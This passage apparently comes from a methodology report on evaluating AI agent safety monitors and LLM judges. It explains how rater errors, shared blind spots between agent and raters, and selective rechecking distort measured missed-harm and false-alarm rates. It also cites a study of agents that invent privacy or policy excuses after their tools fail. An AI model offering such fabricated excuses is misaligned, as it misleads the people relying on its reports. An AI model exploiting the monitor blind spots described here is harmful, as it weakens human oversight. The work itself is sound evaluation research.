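All the commands were dangerous by construction, so auto mode's true missed-harm rate on them is 116 out of 1,053, or 11.0%. An evaluator who had only the 143 commands that testers caught would have reported 6 out of 143, or 4.2%. On the 910 commands that testers approved, auto mode missed 12.1%.

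The testers' mistakes and auto mode's were not conditionally independent. If they had been, auto mode would have missed about 16 of the 143 commands the testers caught. It missed 6, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. Auto mode was more likely to catch the commands that testers caught than the ones they missed. Even a correlation of about 0.09 between the two sets of mistakes cuts the measured miss rate by more than half, because testers caught so few commands that the ones they caught were unusual.

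Treating a tester's approval as proof of safety would distort the results even more. Auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 approved commands, so its false-alarm rate would appear to be 88%, although all 800 blocks were correct. The rate is high because people approved so many dangerous commands. Dependence between errors has little effect on it, since the rate would have been 89% with independent errors.

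People also notice less as they tire. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A collection of noticed harms therefore depends partly on how long people had been working when the harms occurred.

The same problem may affect the 17% missed-harm rate that Anthropic had earlier measured on 52 overeager actions, since a person had noticed each of them. If the pattern from the August study holds for these actions, the classifier misses more than 17% of all overeager actions. But the August commands were clearly dangerous and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so the effect could be larger or smaller with real users.

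Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when they judge a new test only on patients with a confirmed diagnosis (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019). Their review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found 51 statistical methods for studies in which some patients lack a confirmed diagnosis. Most of these methods require a random or otherwise predictable rule for choosing whose diagnosis to confirm, and cases confirmed only because someone noticed them weren't chosen by such a rule.

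### When the agent and the rater make the same mistakes

Even when raters label every case, they may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both overlook the same harm, their verdicts agree and the evaluator sees no error. If the agent's and raters' error rates stay fixed, each additional shared mistake removes one apparent missed harm and one apparent false alarm. Shared mistakes therefore counteract the increase in reported rates that label errors otherwise cause.

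The table shows which effect is larger in the running example, where the agent's true rates are 5% and 2%. "Fully shared" means the agent errs only on cases where the rater also errs.

| Prevalence | Errors | Reported missed harm | Reported false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Independent | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| 10% | Fully shared | 20.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | Independent | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 50% | Fully shared | 3.2% | 4.8% |

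With fully shared errors and 10% prevalence, the reported missed-harm rate is too high and the false-alarm rate too low. At 50% prevalence, the directions reverse.

Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) derive this result for medical tests in general in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*. They show that shared errors can make a test look better or worse than it is, whereas some researchers had argued that they always make it look better. The direction depends on prevalence, the test's true error rates and how strongly the errors overlap among sick and healthy patients. In one of their examples, the test and the reference each miss 20% of sick patients and wrongly flag 20% of healthy ones, and their errors overlap moderately. The test's measured miss rate is then too high when the disease is rare and too low when it is common, while its measured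 false-alarm rate is biased in the opposite direction.

Errors can also overlap less than chance would predict. This might happen if the agent reads only commands and the rater sees only their results, so each catches what the other misses. Both reported rates would then be even higher than with independent errors.

An evaluator who suspects that errors are dependent therefore can't assume the true rates are better or worse than the reported ones. Some statistical models allow for dependent errors, but it is better to choose raters and evidence that make shared mistakes less likely.

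### Who labels the cases

A person who wrote a test case knows what it is supposed to show and may see the intended harm even if the record doesn't support it. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, avoids this by using two experts to build and validate the tasks and two others to label the results.

Language models can label thousands of cases cheaply, but the agent is usually a language model too and may make mistakes on the same cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes when judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

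A standard formula converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors were slightly more correlated, at 0.60.

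Using a model from another company doesn't solve the problem. On the first set of pairs, the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight one, but the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

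Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar dependence among nine older models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their shared answer was right on 90.9% of those, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable minority views. By the same measure, human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three datasets.

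Models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a label is right, and people have to check some of the agreed cases too. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which presents a system that decides whether an agent should act, ask or refuse, used two models to label every action and resolved their disagreements manually. This left the models' shared mistakes in the training data. The paper also reports a human audit of the entire test set, including the labels on which the models had agreed, with 92% human agreement.

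### How many raters per case

Extra raters help a lot if their errors are independent. Suppose three raters label every case in the running example and the majority decides. The majority misses 2.8% of harmful cases instead of 10% and wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless ones instead of 5%. The agent's reported missed-harm rate falls from 36% to 10.9%, and its reported false-alarm rate falls from 3.1% to 2.3%.

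Having three raters judge each of 1,000 cases would take 3,000 verdicts. An evaluator can get the same majority labels with about 2,100 by asking two raters about every case and a third only when they disagree, which happens about 104 times. But this shortcut makes the raters' error rates harder to estimate. If the first two raters overlook the same harm, the third never judges the case, so there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

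To estimate error rates from the verdicts alone, an evaluator needs at least three verdicts on each case. Two raters can produce four patterns of verdicts, which give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: prevalence and two error rates for each rater. Three raters can produce eight patterns, which give seven independent proportions. If the raters' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns, so the error rates can be estimated. The evaluator can collect these verdicts on a random subset of cases, but every rater should read every case in the subset, including those that look obvious.

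When people's standards differ, three raters may be far too few to represent the range of opinion. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how to divide a budget between more raters per item and more items when comparing two models. For one measure on a dataset of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the calculation accounted for each rater's habits across items. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with a strong consensus. This saves money, but predictions of disagreement are only moderately accurate, so the random subset is still necessary.

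### What agreement between raters shows

The chance-corrected figure that most evaluations report is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate expected if each rater handed out the same number of "warranted" labels as before but to random cases.

Two raters in the running example agree on 89.7% of cases. Each flags 13.5% of them, so they would agree on 76.6% by chance, and kappa is 0.56. With the same error rates, their kappa would be 0.72 at 50% prevalence and 0.13 at 1%. A low kappa can therefore result from rare harms rather than careless raters, and kappas from test sets with different prevalence aren't comparable. Shared mistakes also count as agreement, so a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right.

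Kappa can change a lot when a few verdicts change. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small language models that ask the user needless questions. An automatic rule decided when a supervisor should intervene. A human rater judged 60 episodes without seeing the rule's verdicts, and kappa between the rater and the rule was 0.791. The rater then confirmed pressing "no" instead of "yes" by mistake three times. Correcting these mistakes raised kappa to 0.921.

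Both kappas are consistent with disagreements falling from five to two, which would have raised raw agreement from about 92% to 97%. Zavattari and colleagues published both, which is good practice because corrections can introduce bias. A rater who looks for slips only among disagreements will miss any that happened to produce agreement.

### What raters should see

Raters who know the automated verdict may simply accept it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls this a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people under time pressure believe the machine even when it is wrong. Hiding the verdict prevents this, but the paper notes that it also leaves experts without help, and that fully manual benchmarks often contain many errors. One solution is to record a rater's verdict before showing them the model's reasoning, then record any change separately.

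Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, used an automated judge to classify agents' replies after their tools returned empty or broken results. The judge decided whether each reply admitted the failure, treated the result as real data, or invented a privacy or policy reason. A human rater who could see the judge's label agreed with it on 30 of 30 replies. When Singh hid the label until the rater had answered, they agreed on 29 of 32.

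Blinding may explain little or none of that difference. Three extra disagreements could easily be chance, and the judge had classified half of the replies in the blind batch as invented excuses, but none in the first batch. Singh acknowledges that the first result is not a blind estimate of reliability, so the 30 out of 30 can't be used to estimate how often the judge errs. The 29 out of 32 gives at least a rough idea of that for the blind batch's particular mix of replies.

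In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts gave verdicts without seeing the model's identity, the reference label, the automated score or each other's verdict. The researchers calculated the experts' agreement before a third expert settled any disputes. This order matters because raters' verdicts are no longer independent once they have discussed a case.

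Raters can also see clues by accident. In one part of the study by Zavattari and colleagues, the first author was also a rater and saw file names that contained the correct answer in coded form. The author reports not noticing this, and a second rater who saw neutral names agreed with the automatic rule almost as often as the first author did. The team used neutral names in all later studies.

Raters shouldn't know whether the agent intervened, since a refusal suggests that something was wrong. Cutting the record just before the agent's decision hides this, but it also hides consequences, such as a deployment program silently overwriting a source file. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running every action in an isolated copy of the system, whatever the agent decided, and showing raters the result. The instructions then have to specify whether raters should judge the action by its actual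 outcome or only by what the agent could have known.

Too little evidence also changes verdicts. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked two models to check recorded failures of agents that operate web browsers and desktop software. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's 150 verdicts and 13 of the other's. Without screenshots, the first model detected 8 successes wrongly scored as failures, down from 14, and the second detected 6, down from 10.

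Apparent agreement also depends on which answers raters can choose from. Raters in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) chose between allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing, and two raters gave the same answer in 85.5% of 27,819 cases. In 518 of the 4,032 disagreements, one rater chose to warn and the other to send for review. If both answers count as interventions, these disagreements don't affect the missed-harm or false-alarm rate. Evaluators can record the detailed answers and still calculate agreement on whether to intervene, which is the question both rates depend on.

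### Which labels to read again

Many evaluators take a second look only at cases where the system and the label disagree. This can only lower the system's error counts. Evaluators may find that an apparent error was a correct decision, but they never find the errors in cases where the system and the label agree.

The 84 came from a set of 600 responses, each labelled by one of five experts. The table gives the number of cases before and after the second reading.

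| | Human label: jailbroken | Human label: not jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: jailbroken | 186 → 188 | 10 → 8 |
| Evaluator: not jailbroken | 74 → 58 | 330 → 346 |

Both error counts fell, and the denominators changed because relabelled responses moved between the jailbroken and non-jailbroken groups. As a result, the false-negative rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6% and the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. The evaluator had apparently missed all five jailbroken responses from GPT-5.5, but reviewers decided that none of the five was jailbroken, so no responses from that model were still labelled jailbroken.

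Nobody reread the 516 responses on which the evaluator and the first label agreed. But the experts had double-labelled 20% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.80, or about 90% raw agreement. If their errors were independent, about 5% of the first labels were wrong, or about 30 of the 600. The second reading found 18 of these, which leaves about 12 among the agreed cases. If those are spread evenly, the evaluator had about 66 false negatives and 12 false positives. Its false-positive rate would then be about 3.5%, higher than before the correction. This rough estimate suggests that correcting only the labels that disagree with the evaluator can make a rate less accurate.

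Rechecking only the disagreements distorts the rates more when the agent and the rater make the same errors. If a perfect reader did this in the running example and the errors were independent, the measured rates would be 4.5% missed harm and 1.9% false alarms, close to the true rates. If the errors were fully shared, both measured rates would fall to zero, because the rater would agree with every mistake the agent made and none of those cases would be rechecked.

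Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis. In their review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that it is generally not recommended because its estimates are biased. In some versions, researchers also retest a sample of the results that agreed, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call for more research on whether this removes enough of the bias.

Some studies still revise their accuracy figures after retesting disagreements, despite the bias this introduces. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes follow-up tests on 62 results where a new test for brain infections disagreed with the comparison method. Afterwards, the share of comparison positives that the new test also found rose to 95.3%, even though 34 of the disagreements remained unresolved. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer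 Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* also describes retesting disagreements, in a laboratory that didn't know the original results. It reports the findings but leaves the main figures unchanged, which gives readers the extra information without the bias.

Rechecking only one column or row has similar limits. Dong and colleagues audited 150 agent runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. The agent had succeeded in 16 of the misjudged runs, and the task was broken in the other 7. They audited no passes, so they can't tell how many passes were really failures. Correcting only the failures would raise every agent's score, possibly above its true value.

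Dong and colleagues had two models label all 150 runs. Two groups of people then reread the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. Dong and colleagues accepted the models' shared answer for the other 46. If people overturned any of the 30 sampled answers, a similar share of the 46 is probably wrong, and weighting the sample would account for this. The result also depends on the rater. Among the 104 reread runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% when one model rated them to 20.2% when one group of people did.

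*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, has a similar gap. Three raters classified the type of risk in 50 recorded sessions already labelled "unsafe". Their answers show how well people can tell types of risk apart, but not how many sessions labelled "safe" were actually unsafe.

Some evaluators drop disputed cases. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people rated 216 sessions of computer-use agents and agreed on 210. The automated judge matched them on 202 of the 210, or 96.2%. If it had been wrong on all six disputed sessions, its score would have been 93.5%, so dropping them made little difference here. In a test with more disagreement, dropping disputed cases could remove most of the hard ones.

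A random audit avoids these biases if it samples all four cells, one for each combination of agent decision and label, at known rates and weights the cases accordingly. The largest cell, where the agent carries on and the rater sees no problem, needs particular attention. In the running example, it holds about 840 to 860 cases. These include half a missed harm on average if errors are independent, but all five missed harms if errors are fully shared.

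### A recommended design

In the running example, the evaluator could first collect one label for each of the 1,000 cases. Two more raters would then label a random 300 of them, giving each of those 300 the three verdicts needed to estimate error rates. All raters should work separately, without seeing the agent's decision or any automated verdict, and none should have helped write the cases.

A more experienced rater, with more time and fuller evidence, should then reread all 135 cases labelled "warranted". A third of these labels are wrong, and they cause nearly all of the inflation in the missed-harm rate. If the second reading is accurate, 90 harmful cases remain, and the agent misses 4.5 of them on average, which gives the correct rate of 5%. This result assumes that the agent misses the harms the first rater overlooked at the same rate.

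Testing that assumption requires rereading a random sample of the 865 cases labelled "not warranted", ten of which are overlooked harms. A sample of 200 has a 7% chance of including none of the ten. A sample of 400 has a 0.2% chance of including none, and contains between four and five on average. Each sampled case represents slightly more than two cases when the evaluator calculates the rates. Four or five overlooked harms are enough to show that raters overlook harms, but too few to measure precisely how often the agent also misses them. If overlooked harms matter a great deal, the evaluator should reread more cases or plant some known harms.

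The cases for rereading should be shuffled together, with the first labels removed. If the second rater received only "warranted" cases, the selection would reveal the first labels. Singh prevented this in the blind batch by mixing the 16 supposed excuses with 16 other replies.

The whole design takes 2,135 verdicts, whereas having three raters label every case would take 3,000. The evaluator should fix the sample sizes and the rules for settling disagreements before scoring the agent, and should keep the original verdicts when a final label replaces them. Shang and colleagues had people check part of AURA-Eval. Three raters from a pool of six labelled each item without seeing the model judges' verdicts. They were unanimous on 165 items, split two to one on 67 and gave three different answers on 11. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases without overwriting the individual labels.

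Releasing every verdict lets other researchers recalculate the rates under different assumptions. Each record needs to include the case, the verdict, an anonymous code for the rater, the version of the instructions, whether the verdict came from a first or second reading, and the probability that the case was selected for that reading.

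## Correcting the rates with audited labels or a latent-class model

An evaluator who knows how often raters err can use a short calculation to recover the agent's true rates from the reported ones. An audit of some labels can supply the raters' error rates. Without an audit, a latent-class model can infer them from how several raters agree and disagree. If the raters' errors are independent, both methods recover the running example's true rates of 5% and 2% exactly. If the errors aren't independent, both methods can give badly wrong rates, and the latent-class model's output may not reveal the error.

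### A correction for known label errors

Let *b* be the rate at which raters wrongly flag harmless cases, and *c* the rate at which they overlook harmful ones. Correcting the missed-harm rate takes only *b*:

true missed-harm rate = 1 − [P(agent intervenes and label says "warranted") − *b* × P(agent intervenes)] / [P(label says "warranted") − *b*]

In the running example, the agent intervenes in 113 of 1,000 cases, a rater labels 135 "warranted", and on average 86.4 cases are in both groups. The fraction of harms the agent catches is (0.0864 − 0.05 × 0.113) / (0.135 − 0.05) = 0.95, so it misses 5%.

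The two subtractions remove the flags that raters would have produced if every case had been harmless, so only harmful cases contribute to what remains. Raters flag harmful cases at rate 1 − *c* and harmless ones at rate *b*, so each harmful case contributes 1 − *b* − *c* on average. This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the share of harmful cases in which the agent intervened.

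The matching formula for false alarms takes only *c*:

true false-alarm rate = [P(agent intervenes and label says "not warranted") − *c* × P(agent intervenes)] / [P(label says "not warranted") − *c*]

Here this is (0.0266 − 0.1 × 0.113) / (0.865 − 0.1), which is 2%.

Gart and Buck published this correction for medical tests in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published another version in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two are equivalent. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the same result step by step.

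Similar algebra gives the corrected prevalence, (0.135 − *b*) / (1 − *b* − *c*), or 10%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this correction to estimate what share of a model's answers are right when the people checking them make mistakes. The formula works only if raters flag harmful and harmless cases at different rates, since otherwise the denominator is zero.

Correcting for label errors can change a miss rate enough to affect a practical decision. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV. Judged against biopsies, the test seemed to miss 35% of cases. But an earlier publication had estimated that biopsies themselves miss 26% of cases and wrongly flag 9% of patients without such changes. Correcting for those errors lowered the test's estimated miss rate to 11%.

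### Where the correction breaks down

The corrected missed-harm rate is very sensitive to *b*. If the evaluator in the running example put *b* at 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give 13.8%. At 6% it would give −6.2%, which is impossible. When harm is rare, subtracting the wrong flags leaves a small remainder, so a slight error in *b* changes the result a great deal.

In simulations with independent errors, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the correction was accurate on average at most prevalence levels. But when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%, it could produce rates below zero or above 100%. At 1% prevalence, some denominators were so close to zero that the average estimated detection rate exceeded five trillion.

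Impossible results can also occur at moderate prevalence. One of Sherwin's worked examples has 110 patients, about 55% of them ill, and a reference method that misses 25% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of −1.5%, which Sherwin reports as a specificity of 1.00, meaning no false alarms. Rounding a negative rate to zero hides a sign that the sample may be too small, the rater error rates may be wrong, or the agent and the raters may be making the same mistakes.

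If the agent in the running example erred only where the rater also erred, the formulas would give −20% missed harm and −0.8% false alarms. Rates can't be negative, so these figures would alert the evaluator to a problem. Milder dependence between the agent's and rater's errors is harder to spot. If shared mistakes moved just four more of the agent's interventions into the "warranted" group, the estimated missed-harm rate would fall from 5% to about 0.3%, making the agent look excellent.

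An evaluator also has to calculate *b* as a share of the harmless cases, not of the "warranted" labels. In the running example, *b* is 5%, because raters wrongly flagged 45 of the 900 harmless cases, even though an audit of the "warranted" labels would find a third of them wrong. A value of *b* from another test set is a poor substitute, because raters wrongly flag more harmless cases when those cases look suspicious.

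If a second reader has reread every "warranted" case, as in the design recommended earlier, the evaluator can score the agent directly on the corrected labels. The formula is most useful when the audit covers only a sample.

### How the Dawid-Skene model works

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In one example, five anaesthetists judged whether patients were fit for surgery. For an agent evaluation with two possible verdicts, the model's parameters are the prevalence of harm and, for each rater, a rate of overlooking harms and a rate of flagging harmless cases.

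A set of verdicts on a case can arise in two ways, since the case may be harmful or harmless. The model adds the two probabilities:

likelihood of a case's verdicts = prevalence × (product of the raters' probabilities of giving these verdicts on a harmful case) + (1 − prevalence) × (product of the same probabilities on a harmless case)

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together assumes conditional independence, meaning that raters' labels are independent of one another given the case's true label. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of the likelihoods of the individual cases, and fitting the model means finding the prevalence and error rates that maximise it. Dawid and Skene used the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which they call "slow but sure". It alternates between estimating the probability of each possible true label for every case and using those probabilities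 to update the prevalence and the raters' error rates.

1. Start by treating the majority verdict on each case as correct. From these provisional answers, calculate the prevalence and each rater's error rates.
2. Use the current prevalence and error rates to calculate each case's probability of being harmful. This is the harmful part of the likelihood divided by the whole.
3. Recalculate the prevalence as the average of these probabilities. Then recalculate each rater's error rates, counting a case with a probability of 79% as 0.79 of a harmful case and 0.21 of a harmless one.
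4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising by more than a tiny amount chosen in advance.

With three raters from the running example and the expected number of each pattern of votes, the estimates develop as follows.

| | Prevalence | Harms overlooked | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| After one round | 10.1% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| After two rounds | 10.1% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
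| Final | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so running it from several starting points is sensible.

The fitted model gives these probabilities.

| Votes for "warranted" | Expected cases | Truly harmful | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 99.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 30.7 | 24.3 | 79% |
| 1 of 3 | 124.5 | 2.7 | 2% |
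| 0 of 3 | 771.7 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

A two-to-one vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because harmless cases are nine times as common and some attract two wrong flags.

Majority voting also makes raters look more accurate than the latent-class model does. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) used chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently looked for thickening of the lung lining. Measured against the majority, they missed 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of cases, while the model's estimates were 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%. When two radiologists miss the same case, the majority verdict is "healthy" and their misses aren't counted, whereas the model allows for such cases. Its estimates were rough, though, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

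### From case probabilities to the agent's rates

An evaluator can use the three raters' verdicts in several ways to score the agent.

| Method | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| Weighting cases by probabilities from the raters alone | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| Model that includes the agent's decisions | 5.0% | 2.0% |

Weighting each case by its probability of harm gives a worse estimate of the missed-harm rate than majority voting does, although it seems more careful because it keeps the uncertainty in each label. A case with a 79% probability of harm counts as 0.79 of a harmful case and, if the agent carried on, as 0.79 of a missed harm.

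The cases with two votes to one for "warranted" show why. There are about 31 of them, 24.3 harmful and 6.4 harmless. The agent carries on in 1.2 of the harmful cases and 6.3 of the harmless ones, or 7.5 in all. Only 16% of those 7.5 are harmful, but the method gives each a weight of 79% and so counts 5.9 missed harms instead of 1.2. The 79% is the harmful share of all the two-to-one cases, which is far too high for the ones where a fairly accurate agent carried on.

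This can be written as a formula. Let *w* be a case's probability of harm given the raters' verdicts alone. Among cases with the same verdicts, a share *w* is harmful, and the agent carries on in a share *m* of those. The remaining 1 − *w* is harmless, and the agent carries on in 1 − *f* of those. Multiplying by the weight *w*, averaging over all cases and dividing by the prevalence gives:

weighted missed-harm rate = *m* + (1 − *m* − *f*) × [average of *w*(1 − *w*)] / prevalence

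The factor 1 − *m* − *f* also appears in the earlier bias formulas. In the running example, the average of *w*(1 − *w*) is 0.0079, so the bias is 0.93 × 0.079, or 7.4 percentage points. The bias disappears only if the raters' verdicts leave no doubt about any case.

The joint model treats the agent as a fourth rater and calculates each case's probability of harm from all four decisions, including whether the agent intervened. Adding up these probabilities for the cases in which the agent did not intervene gives 5.0, the number of harms it actually missed.

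The drawback is that the agent's decisions now help determine the estimate of the truth against which the evaluator scores it. The agent also has the most influence on that estimate, because it is more accurate than any of the three raters. A rater's flag multiplies the odds of harm by 18, and an intervention by the agent multiplies them by 47.5. If only one of the three raters flags a case, its probability of harm is 2%, but if the agent also intervenes, the probability rises to 51%. If an agent regularly ignored some type of privacy violation, the model might treat those cases as harmless whenever the raters were split. Two agents scored in separate joint models would also be scored against slightly different estimates of the truth.

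An evaluator can fit the latent-class model to the raters' labels alone, so that the agent's outputs don't affect the estimated truth, and then put the estimated *b* and *c* into the correction formulas. In the running example, this also gives corrected rates of 5% and 2%. Like the joint model, this method assumes that the agent and the raters err independently, which is doubtful when the raters are language models too.

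### How many verdicts the model needs

The model needs at least three raters, as the earlier count of unknowns showed. With two, very different explanations fit equally well. The verdicts of two raters in the running example are consistent with the true figures, but also with these:

- Prevalence is 22%, and the raters overlook 38% of harms but never wrongly flag anything.
- Prevalence is 8%, and the raters overlook nothing but wrongly flag 6% of harmless cases.

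All three accounts predict the same numbers of agreements and disagreements, so collecting more cases wouldn't help distinguish them. The correction formula gives a missed-harm rate of 36% for the first alternative and −6% for the second.

*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports this problem in 93 samples from foot wounds. When the researchers fitted a model to two laboratory tests, the estimates changed with the starting values, so the researchers set those estimates aside. Adding a third test produced usable estimates, but these put a PCR test's missed-infection rate and a culture test's false-alarm rate at zero, and 93 samples are too few to establish that either rate is zero.

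Walter and Irwig describe a method that needs only two raters, who both label two test sets with different prevalence. Their labels give six independent proportions from which to estimate six unknowns (one prevalence per set and two error rates per rater). An evaluator could use a sample of everyday actions and a set with many suspected harms. The method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both sets, which is unlikely if the second set contains obvious attacks.

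Four parties, such as three raters and an agent, can produce 16 patterns of verdicts. The proportions of cases with each pattern must sum to one, so 15 of them are independent, and the model has nine unknowns to estimate. The evaluator can use the six spare proportions to test whether the model fits. The analysis can also include cases that lack some raters' verdicts, since the model accepts missing verdicts.

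### Swapped classes, priors and small test sets

Fitting the model doesn't determine which of its two groups is the harmful one. In the running example, a prevalence of 10% with good raters fits exactly as well as a prevalence of 90% with raters who overlook 95% of harms and flag 90% of harmless cases. Starting the fit from the majority vote usually leads to the first solution. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) rules out the swapped solution by requiring each test to flag ill patients at least as often as healthy ones.

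Many programs also use a prior, a starting belief about the parameters that they update with the data. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) presents a package called rater. Its default prior acts like eight imaginary verdicts per rater for each type of case, 60% of them correct, plus a handful of imaginary cases split evenly between the types.

This prior is weak but can matter when harm is rare. Suppose three raters label 300 cases, 30 of them harmful, and on average each rater overlooks 3 harmful cases and wrongly flags 13.5 harmless ones. Even if the true status of every case were known, the prior would raise the estimated rate of overlooking harms from 10% to 16%, and the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 6%. A one-point change in *b* is enough to make the corrected missed-harm rate negative. Evaluators should choose a prior that reflects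 what they know about their raters and check how much the results change with a different one.

If many raters each label only a few cases, a hierarchical version of the model helps. It assumes that the raters are somewhat alike and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average. Pullin and colleagues report that the hierarchical version generally predicted labels better than the original model in earlier simulations and examples.

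*AGORA* (Ahn, November 2026) uses a different model for small test sets. It gives each item a single hidden quality. Each judge has a sensitivity, which describes how closely their scores follow that quality, and a set of thresholds for using the rating scale. The table shows how well the combined scores of five language-model judges matched human rankings on sets of 50 items, with 1 being a perfect match. GLAD models judges' ability and items' difficulty, and MACE is designed to identify judges who answer carelessly.

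| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.402 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.529 | 0.678 | 0.399 |
| GLAD | 0.543 | 0.680 | 0.405 |
| MACE | 0.546 | 0.682 | 0.404 |
| AGORA | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.409 |

On the full set of 1,600 news summaries, Dawid-Skene scored 0.555 and AGORA 0.556, so Dawid-Skene's disadvantage on the news summaries came from having too few items. In another test with 30 random panels of judges, Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain average on all three sets of 50.

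These results probably have little bearing on verdicts with only two options. On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene estimates a table of 25 cells per judge and AGORA only five parameters. With two verdicts, each model has two free parameters per judge, so AGORA is no longer simpler. Ahn also measured how well the methods rank items by quality, which is a different task from estimating error rates. The warning about sample size still applies, since 50 cases from the running example would contain about five harms.

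### Why shared mistakes look like accuracy

The main objection to these models is that they can't tell agreement on the truth from agreement on a mistake. With three raters, the reason is visible in the algebra. Let *d* be a rater's discrimination, the rate at which they flag harmful cases minus the rate at which they flag harmless ones. If errors are independent, the covariance between two raters' verdicts (how often both flag a case, beyond what chance would produce) is:

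covariance of raters A and B = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × *d*(A) × *d*(B)

Combining the three pairs gives:

*d*(A)² = (covariance of A and B) × (covariance of A and C) / [(covariance of B and C) × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)]

If raters B and C share mistakes, their covariance rises. This lowers rater A's estimated discrimination, even though A's ratings are unchanged, and makes B and C appear better than they are. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives closed-form estimates for three tests and concludes that these estimates have "no basis" when independence fails.

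The table applies this to the running example. Every rater still overlooks 10% of harms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. "Half shared" means that half of each rater's mistakes are on cases that all the raters concerned get wrong, and the other half occur independently. The last column shows the result of putting the estimated *b* into the correction formula. The agent's errors remain independent of the raters', and its true missed-harm rate is 5% throughout.

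| Raters' mistakes | Estimated prevalence | A: overlooked / wrongly flagged | B and C: overlooked / wrongly flagged | Agent's corrected missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.0% | 10% / 5% | 10% / 5% | 5% |
| B and C half shared | 12.0% | 28% / 6% | 5% / 2% | −0.3% from A's labels, 24% from B's or C's |
| All half shared | 11.7% | 4% / 3% | 4% / 3% | 24% |
| All fully shared | 13.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 36% |

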